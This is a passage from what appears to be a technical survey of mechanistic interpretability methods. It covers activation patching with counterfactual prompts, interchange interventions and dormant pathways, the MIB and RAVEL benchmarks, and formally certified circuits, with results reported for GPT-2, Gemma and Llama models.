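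Gaussian noise causes a more serious problem because no setting of the original variables produces a noised embedding. The original mixing therefore doesn't describe the run. The researcher could treat the noise as an extra latent, but in GPT-2 small it would have 768 dimensions for every corrupted token, and it would change at the same time as the variable under study.

### Edits with several possible wordings

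Even a change to one variable can be worded in several ways. To change a patient's gender, for example, a researcher could replace "male" with "female", change the pronouns, or do both. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that this makes many counterfactual prompts ill-defined as interventions. Each edit is a precise change of tokens, but "changing the patient's gender" has a single effect only if every wording has the same effect, a condition known in causal inference as treatment variation irrelevance.

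When the patient's gender was changed in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time. When one sentence was paraphrased instead, it changed its answer 14.1 percent of the time. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the 14.9 percent figure alone isn't evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

The proposed baseline is a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and changes about the same share of tokens as the targeted edit. The targeted edit counts as having an effect only if it changes the output significantly more than the paraphrase does. Matching the share of changed tokens matters because larger paraphrases can change more answers. On one medical question, the share of answers that changed rose from 6 to 14 percent as the share of tokens altered by the paraphrase rose from 5 to 60 percent.

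Yang and colleagues used this baseline to recheck a study of how two Llama models respond to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for more expressive language in the smaller model. The tests used 100 patient descriptions, so they could have missed small effects. Some effects are still detectable against this baseline. Swapping the patient's gender changed 87 percent of the smaller model's answers when the question was whether the patient was male. In a larger test on biographies, changing the person's gender to female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds for "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5.

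Yang and colleagues measured only outputs, but the same problem should affect patching. In the theorems' terms, the wording is another latent that changes along with the intended one, so a head that responds to the wording would appear to track the intended variable. Patching from a matched paraphrase as well would give each head its own baseline. This comparison would have to use raw changes in the logit difference. A paraphrase barely changes the answer, so the usual patching effect would divide by a number close to zero.

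### Whether known weights remove the need for diversity

Interpretability researchers have some advantages over the observer in the theorems. Lorenz and Tull (2026) point out in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that these researchers know the low-level model perfectly. Researchers can read every weight, record activations almost without measurement error and run as many prompts as their budget allows.

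Exact activations and unlimited prompts solve the estimation problem, but the environments must still be diverse. In the earlier example with two Gaussian latents, environments with equal variances would still leave the latents mixed.

Choosing prompts that vary the features separately helps more. Suppose an activation equals $2s + 3t$, where $s$ is 1 for positive sentiment and $t$ is 1 if the topic is sport, and both are 0 otherwise. If every positive text in the dataset is about sport and no other text is, the activation is always 5 or 0, and it could depend on sentiment, topic or both. Adding one positive text about cooking gives an activation of 2, which shows that both contribute.

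A fixed dataset might contain no text that separates sentiment from topic. A researcher can write one, but first has to think of separating the two. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet distinguishes them.

Reading the weights can sometimes reveal what a missing prompt would have shown. In the earlier three-component network, the formula for $h_3$ shows that $h_3$ compares A with B, even though patching from (0,0) gives it a score of zero. The formula shows this because its inputs are already labeled. In a language model, the weights also determine what every component outputs for every prompt, but the variables that the components represent aren't labeled, so researchers still need prompts in which the candidate variables differ.

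### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Diverse inputs may be necessary, but they aren't sufficient. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to list every circuit and test whether each one computed XOR by itself.

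They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each as a set of logic gates, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could represent each algorithm's variables. Both algorithms had mappings that passed every interchange intervention, 159 in total.

More prompts would not have helped, because XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise Méloux and colleagues added. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline stopped being significant beyond four gates.

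The counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. Two circuits that differ by one neuron count as separate circuits, and some may be interchangeable, as many of the Pythia circuits were. The circuit test also removes everything outside the circuit, so a route that can compute XOR may pass even if it contributes little in the intact network. The interchange interventions are stricter, but they still couldn't distinguish between the two algorithms.

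Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result about interchange interventions. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers often apply an alignment map, an invertible function that rearranges a layer's activations into parts that should match the algorithm's variables. They swap one part between two runs, undo the map and let the network continue. Distributed alignment search, for example, learns a linear alignment map.

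If the map can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm that solves the task will match almost any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, that every possible output has an activation at each layer that produces it, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables. It also assumes that the set of inputs is countable, which is true of the set of all finite texts.

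In the proof, every input has its own activation, so a complicated enough map can label each activation with the values the algorithm would have at that point. After a swap, the map can send the new combination of values to an activation that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. The theorem covers swaps between any inputs, so adding more prompts can't rule out a false match. The identifiability theorems for nonlinear mixing avoid false matches by restricting how the latents vary between environments, whereas an alignment map only has to produce the right answers.

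In experiments, nonlinear maps reached 100 percent accuracy on the indirect object task in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues consider this intuitive support for linear maps but have no formal argument for it.

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't show that researchers can learn one that works on new inputs. The learned maps failed when the training and test sentences contained different names. So new names can expose some false matches in practice, even though no set of prompts rules out every possible map.

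### Patches that use a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that linear maps can also mislead, using a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. The hidden values are $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. So $h_1$ varies with the input without affecting the output, and $h_2$ is always zero, though changing it would change the output.

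Suppose a researcher patches the direction in which $h_1$ and $h_2$ increase equally. This replaces their sum with its value from another run and leaves their difference and $h_3$ alone:

| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch works perfectly, even though the normal network passes the signal only through $h_3$. It uses the variation in $h_1$ to activate $h_2$, a hidden pathway like the one in Grant and colleagues' example. Makelov and colleagues call $h_2$ a dormant pathway.

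They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They used pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, and learned a direction in the layer 8 MLP's activations that seemed to encode this order. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7 percent. But the MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations don't affect its output. When they removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, patching reduced the logit difference by only 13.5 percent. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the logit difference.

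A direction in the residual stream passed a similar check. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 140.7 percent, so the model usually switched to the other name. The reduction was still 127.5 percent after Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the name movers can't use to direct their attention.

The test sentences didn't expose the problem, even though they contained new names, objects and templates. The network's weights and the comparison with the whole MLP revealed it.

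Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They argue that the directions a model uses will often include parts that later weights ignore, because natural activations vary in those directions. As evidence, they apply the removal test to $h_3$ in the copying network. Patching from 5 into 1 then gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject $h_3$, the one value the network really uses.

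This calculation depends on the direction's length. Removing the ignored part shortens the direction, and Wu, Geiger and colleagues patch along it without restoring its length to 1, although Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires a length of 1. With the length restored, the result is 5 and $h_3$ passes, but so does the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$. The output depends on only one combination of the hidden values, so removing the ignored part leaves the same direction in both cases. The test therefore can't detect the dormant pathway in this small network. It is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the MLP's output weights read many dimensions.

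The two groups also disagree about what counts as success. The MLP patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They note that a patch could halve a tiny logit difference without affecting behavior. But the average difference here was about 3.5, and reducing it by 46.7 percent lowers the odds favoring the correct name from about 33:1 to 6:1. Makelov and colleagues consider this large for a single component.

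In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned directions in GPT-2 XL that changed one fact into another, using a single pair of facts for each direction. Wu, Geiger and colleagues have a stronger objection to this experiment, which is that such a direction only has to reproduce one answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

Their measurements agree despite the dispute. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 small, they also found the order of the names in the residual stream after layer 8 and almost no sign of it in the MLP. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what an explanation is for. A dormant pathway is a real discovery about the network if the aim is to control the output, but it is the wrong answer if the aim is to find out how the model normally solves the task.

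### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that papers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, as economists do. Researchers would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and how they support it. They would then list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For activation patching, Lin and Liu suggest three assumptions: the circuit includes every relevant pathway, the patch doesn't activate dormant pathways, and the metric captures the behavior.

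In an audit of ten papers, one person searched the main texts. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions it needed, and three did so in part.

Two people then coded 30 papers and again recorded no dedicated sections. They judged that 19 to 26 papers used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Under the stricter rule for resolving them, only 2 of the 7 papers on activation patching did so. But the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so the count of zero is weak evidence about the full papers. The evidence for missing sections comes mainly from the first ten papers, which Lin and Liu chose by hand.

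The suggested list of three assumptions for activation patching also leaves out the corrupted prompts. A paper could state all three without saying which variables its corruption changed, or whether it ever changed any of them separately.

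## Choosing counterfactuals that isolate one variable

A single edit usually changes several variables at once, so isolating one requires a set of edits that change them in different combinations. The indirect object task is simple enough that researchers can work out such a set by hand.

### A set of edits for the indirect object task

Take the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". A component might respond to the two names that the sentence introduces, to which of them is repeated (the first or the second), or to whether any name repeats at all. In this table, 1 means that an edit changes the variable and 0 means that it doesn't:

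| Edit | Names in the sentence | Names introduced | Repeated position | Any name repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename both people consistently | Alice, Bob … Alice | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the second "John" with "Mary" | John, Mary … Mary | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Replace the second "John" with a third name | John, Mary … Carol | 0 | no value | 1 |
| Use three new names | Alice, Bob … Carol | 1 | no value | 1 |

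Suppose a researcher patches a component's activation from each edited prompt into the clean run and records how far the logit difference falls. Every patch then starts from the same run, and using the raw fall avoids dividing by a different gap for each edit. If effects add, each fall $e$ is the sum of the component's dependences $\beta$ on the variables that changed:

$$\begin{aligned}
e_{\text{rename}} &= \beta_{\text{names}} \\
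e_{\text{Mary}} &= \beta_{\text{position}} \\
e_{\text{third}} &= v\,\beta_{\text{position}} + \beta_{\text{repeat}} \\
e_{\text{new}} &= \beta_{\text{names}} + v\,\beta_{\text{position}} + \beta_{\text{repeat}}
\end{aligned}$$

The number $v$ is how much of the position effect to count when no position is repeated. Once the researcher chooses $v$, the three columns are linearly independent, as in the theorem on joint interventions, and the equations have one solution. The equations also provide a check, because the fall with three new names should equal the sum of the falls from renaming and from the third name. The "Mary" edit is needed to separate the repeated position from the repetition, which always change together in the other three edits.

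Suppose the four falls are 0.2, 2.0, 1.3 and 1.5 (these numbers are invented). The check holds, since 0.2 + 1.3 = 1.5. The component depends weakly on the names (0.2) and strongly on the position (2.0). But its dependence on repetition is 1.3 if $v$ is 0, 0.3 if $v$ is one half, and −0.7 if $v$ is 1. We can't tell from the prompts which value is right, because removing a sentence's repetition also removes its repeated position.

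The researcher would be safer treating the last two columns as one variable with three values: the first name repeats, the second name repeats, or neither does. The researcher can then report a fall of 2.0 for moving the repetition and 1.3 for removing it, without dividing the 1.3 between two causes.

Adding effects also fails when one variable determines what another one does. Imagine a head that adds 1 to the logit of whichever introduced name isn't repeated, or 0.5 to each if neither is. On the clean prompt it favors "Mary" and contributes 1 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Patching in its output from the edited prompts gives:

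| Edit | What the head adds | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rename both people consistently | 1 to "Bob" | 1 |
| Replace the second "John" with "Mary" | 1 to "John" | 2 |
| Replace the second "John" with a third name | 0.5 to "John", 0.5 to "Mary" | 1 |
| Use three new names | 0.5 to "Alice", 0.5 to "Bob" | 1 |

The check fails here because the falls from renaming and from the third name add up to 2, but three new names give a fall of only 1. The head's response to position depends on which names are available to copy, so there is no single "position effect" to solve for.

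A fifth edit, "Alice and Bob … Bob", completes the six combinations of two pairs of names and three states of repetition. The researcher can then report each combination separately without assuming that effects add. However, the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables with two values each have 1,024 combinations, while a clean prompt and ten edits would be enough if effects added.

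The first table leaves out the repeated name, which the "Mary" edit changes along with the position. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, separate the two by also reversing the order of the introduced names:

| Names in the sentence | Repeated position | Repeated name | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick, John … Nick | First | Nick | John |
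| John, Nick … Nick | Second | Nick | John |
| Nick, John … John | Second | John | Nick |
| John, Nick … John | First | John | Nick |

These prompts cover every combination of position and name. Mueller and colleagues used them on the four S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small and modeled the logit difference as a constant plus one term for each variable. The best assignment of whole heads to variables matched heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 to the position and head 8.10 to the repeated name.

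The correct answer still changes whenever the repeated name does, so patching would not distinguish a head that signals "avoid Nick" from one that signals "answer John". Replacing only John, as in "Nick and Max … Nick", would change the answer but keep the repeated name the same.

### The change test and the invariance test

Researchers can run two tests on a candidate that might carry a variable, such as a head or a direction, by patching it from a source prompt into a base prompt. If the variable differs between the prompts, the output should change to the correct answer for the variable's new value, and if only other variables differ, the output should stay the same. The candidate should pass both tests because either is easy to pass alone. Replacing a whole layer often changes the answer, and replacing something irrelevant never does.

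MIB includes RAVEL, a benchmark on facts about cities, which applies both tests by varying the question. Suppose a researcher patches the supposed "continent" direction from a source prompt about Tokyo into a base prompt about Paris. "Paris is on the continent of" should now produce "Asia", but a question about the language of Paris should still produce "French". Half of the base prompts ask about the patched attribute, and half ask about another. The source prompts either ask a different question from the base prompt or are random Wikipedia sentences that mention a city, so copying the source's answer wouldn't help.

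The benchmark's score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of patches after which the model gives the predicted answer. For continents in Gemma-2-2B, replacing the full activation vector averaged 48 percent across layers. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) measured 61 percent for a random subspace, a small set of randomly chosen directions. The random subspace probably scores higher because patching it changes almost nothing, and the answer should stay the same for at least half of the prompts. Distributed alignment search, which learns its directions from examples of both tests, averaged 75 percent.

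MIB's multiple-choice questions separate the position of the right option from its letter. In one base prompt, options A to D are gray, black, white and pink, and the answer is D for pink. Three kinds of source prompt move pink to third place, change the letters to E, Z, F and L, or do both. The answer after a patch depends on what the patched activation carries:

| Source prompt | Source's own answer | Patch carries neither | Patch carries the position | Patch carries the letter |
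|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position differs | C | D | C | C |
| Letters differ | L | D | D | L |
| Both differ | F | D | C | F |

Only the source prompt in which both the position and the letters differ gives three different predictions. When Muratore and Mathis retrained distributed alignment search to find the position, its accuracy was 100 percent when only the position differed, 89.5 percent when only the letters differed and 85.6 percent when both did. The average of 91.7 percent is therefore higher than the accuracy on the prompts where both differed, which are the most informative.

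A patch that does nothing scores 33 percent on the position variable, because it gets every letters-only pair right. In the indirect object task, the same patch scores 100 percent on the repeated name, because changing that signal alone isn't supposed to flip the answer. Accuracy therefore can't show whether a method has found this variable, so MIB compares the logit difference after each patch with the value its linear model predicts. The mean squared error is 5.39 for the patch that does nothing, 3.69 for a random subspace and 2.08 for distributed alignment search.

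Well-chosen prompts can't reveal a variable that the model doesn't have. MIB tests whether a model doing two-digit addition represents the carry from the units column. Patching the carry from 11 + 71 into 17 + 75 should change the answer from 92 to 82. (The paper says these pairs leave the carry unchanged, but this example changes it.) Distributed alignment search reached 35 percent at its best layer in Gemma-2-2B and 65 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 26 percent for a random subspace in both. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable or represent it in a form that linear directions can't capture.

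The benchmark leaves out prompts that the model answers wrongly, so neither test covers the model's mistakes. It provides eight edits for the indirect object task, but its ranking of circuit-finding methods uses only the one that replaces the second "John" with a third name. A high rank therefore doesn't show that a method's circuits would also do well on the other seven.

### Matched pairs and the variety of source prompts

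Researchers have to prepare matched pairs and decide in advance what answer each patch should produce. Muratore and Mathis measured how much each of these steps contributes. In their method, the researcher lists the possible answers and states how a patch should change them. For the position variable, the answer to the base prompt should move to the position of the source prompt's answer. They then use training to search for directions that produce this change, with the model's own probabilities as the target instead of an answer key.

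They ran the comparison at the last token in layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, with three training runs per condition:

| Source prompts | Pairing | Training target | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIB's source prompts | MIB's pairs | Correct answer | 91.40% |
| MIB's source prompts | Shuffled | Correct answer | 90.06% |
| MIB's source prompts | MIB's pairs | Model's probabilities | 89.94% |
| MIB's source prompts | Shuffled | Model's probabilities | 89.87% |
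| The 108 base prompts | Random | Model's probabilities | 84.24% |
| All 383 usable prompts | Random | Model's probabilities | 90.84% |

The first five rows use the same 108 base prompts. Shuffling the pairs lowered the score by 1.34 percentage points when the target was the correct answer and by 0.07 when it was the model's probabilities. Drawing the source prompts from the 108 base prompts lowered it by another 5.63 points. Random pairing over all 383 prompts came within 0.56 points of full supervision, a gap smaller than the 0.8 points that one test pair contributes.

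Variety among the source prompts therefore mattered more here than careful matching. The 383 prompts are those left from a pool of 440 after Muratore and Mathis removed the ones that the model answered wrongly. The full pool had exactly four prompts for each of the 110 questions in MIB's training set, so it probably contained each original question and its three edited versions. If so, random pairing makes it unnecessary to match prompts, but someone still has to write prompts in which position and letters vary separately.

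The position of the correct option also suits random pairing. If the four possible positions are equally common, two random prompts differ in position about three times out of four, and the remaining pairs test invariance. By contrast, if only 1 percent of prompts had some property, about 2 percent of random pairs would differ in it, leaving few examples for the change test.

Results from one task, model and layer can show that matched pairs aren't always necessary, but not how large or varied the pool must be for another variable, or whether the ranking of these costs would hold in another model. On RAVEL, the same method scored below distributed alignment search for all three attributes in both models tested. Muratore and Mathis attribute this to vague targets, since the model's most likely answer was the correct continent on only 43.8 percent of prompts. The comparison didn't isolate the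 effect of pairing, but it shows that the model's own probabilities can be a poor substitute for known answers.

The model's own probabilities can be a better training target than correct answers, particularly where the model makes mistakes. In an experiment on school science questions, Muratore and Mathis took 111 test pairs in which the model answered the source question wrongly. After a patch, the model gave the source's wrong answer to the base prompt 85.9 percent of the time if training had used the model's probabilities, and 72.1 percent if it had used correct answers. A patch copies what the model computed, and the correct answer doesn't describe that when the model is wrong.

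Muratore and Mathis found a limit of their position directions only when they tested new prompt formats. They learned the directions on questions with uppercase letters, then applied them unchanged to questions with options numbered 1 to 4. Patching from a numbered question into a lettered one moved the answer to the right position on 92 to 96 percent of pairs. Patching from a lettered question into a numbered one did so on only 45 to 49 percent, although the model answered 95 percent of numbered questions correctly. The directions encode the position in both formats, but the model seems to also rely on something else when the options are numbered.

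Muratore and Mathis warn that high interchange accuracy doesn't guarantee that the subspace is unique, or even that the model uses it for the named variable, since a patch may work through a dormant pathway. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that nonlinear methods substantially improved scores on MIB's variables. The warning matters more for such flexible methods, because a sufficiently flexible map can also match an algorithm that the network doesn't use.

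### Finding the inputs on which a hypothesis holds

A hypothesis with 70 percent accuracy could be roughly right for all prompts, or exactly right for some and wrong for the rest. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by testing every pair of inputs. They link two inputs if patching in both directions gives the predicted answers, then search for large groups in which at least 98 percent of the pairs are linked.

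One test used GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to compute "(A and B) or C" for three true-or-false statements. The starting hypothesis, that a certain location in layer 7 stored the final answer, predicted about 78 percent of patches correctly. In the group where it worked, "A and B" was always false, so the final answer was the same as C. The location actually stored C, and the hypothesis failed wherever "A and B" was true. Treating "A and B" as a separate variable and repeating the search recovered the rest of the algorithm.

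Li and colleagues also tested the hypothesis that Gemma-2-2B-Instruct uses a positional mechanism for entity binding, with lists of ten items. Only 24 percent of input pairs were linked. The hypothesis held mainly for questions about the first three items and the last one, and failed for the six in between. A classifier using features of the model's activations could pick out new inputs on which the hypothesis was 98 percent accurate.

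The RAVEL result needs more caution. A subspace for the language of a city was 14.3 percent accurate overall, but about 98 percent accurate among English-speaking cities and about the same among Spanish-speaking ones. Within a group that shares a language, a patch that does nothing also gives the predicted answer, so the 98 percent reflects only invariance. The failures between languages show that the subspace doesn't pass the change test. The entity-binding group is more informative because it contains four positions, so many of its patches have to change the answer.

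In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers. They found that no single account of which numbers the model had already added fit its middle layers. Their procedure assigns each candidate algorithm the inputs that it explains to a required accuracy, and assigns any remaining inputs to a trivial model that predicts only the final answer.

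Requiring higher accuracy leaves more inputs unexplained. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, one combination of algorithms explained 88 percent of them with perfect accuracy, while each algorithm alone explained less than half. When the required accuracy was 80 percent, single algorithms explained every input. The task has only two possible outputs, so many patches succeed by chance. Running the same procedure on a random subspace would show how much of the 88 percent comes from selecting inputs where patches succeed by chance.

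Both methods require a lot of computation because they test inputs in pairs. A set of 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs, so patching each pair in both directions takes 999,000 runs per candidate variable. Finding the largest fully linked group is also computationally hard, so Li and colleagues use a greedy search that may miss it. The researcher still has to propose the first hypothesis, and most of the tests involve one variable at a time.

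### Guarantees over a range of patched values

Every method so far depends on a finite set of source prompts. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead require a circuit to work for every patch from a continuous region of inputs. Let $f_G(x)$ be the output of the full network on input $x$, and let $f_C(x \mid \alpha)$ be the output when everything outside the circuit is set to the values $\alpha$. The circuit qualifies if

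$$\| f_C(x \mid \alpha) - f_G(x) \| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha \text{ that an input in the region can produce}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted error. A program called a neural network verifier checks this by calculating bounds on the outputs over the whole region, so it doesn't need to sample inputs. The search starts with the full network and removes a component whenever the verifier confirms that the condition would still hold.

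Hadad and colleagues compared this with two common shortcuts, which set everything outside the circuit to zero or to its average value. They tested small image-recognition networks on four datasets. The percentages are the share of circuits that met the condition over the whole region:

| Dataset | Circuits found with zeros | Circuits found with averages | Certified circuits | Time per certified circuit |
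|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 5,409 seconds |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 100% | 715 seconds |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 100% | 2,907 seconds |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 100% | 176 seconds |

The certified circuits score 100 percent by construction, while between 37 and 67 percent of the circuits found with zeros or averages failed somewhere in the region. Certification didn't make the circuits much larger, but it took between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit, compared with less than a second for the other methods.

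A certified circuit can still contain unnecessary parts. Suppose the correct output is $x_2$, and a circuit takes the exclusive or of three components, which compute $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so removing only one breaks the circuit. A search that removes one component at a time therefore keeps both, even though removing both would leave the output correct. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components to a valid circuit always leaves it valid, and they give conditions on the regions that guarantee this property.

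The guarantee covers only the chosen region, which in these experiments consisted of small changes to an image's pixels. Current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. Language is a further problem because a continuous region of embeddings that included both "John" and "Mary" would also include vectors between them that correspond to no word. A circuit might fail the condition only because of those off-distribution inputs, even if it worked for every real name.
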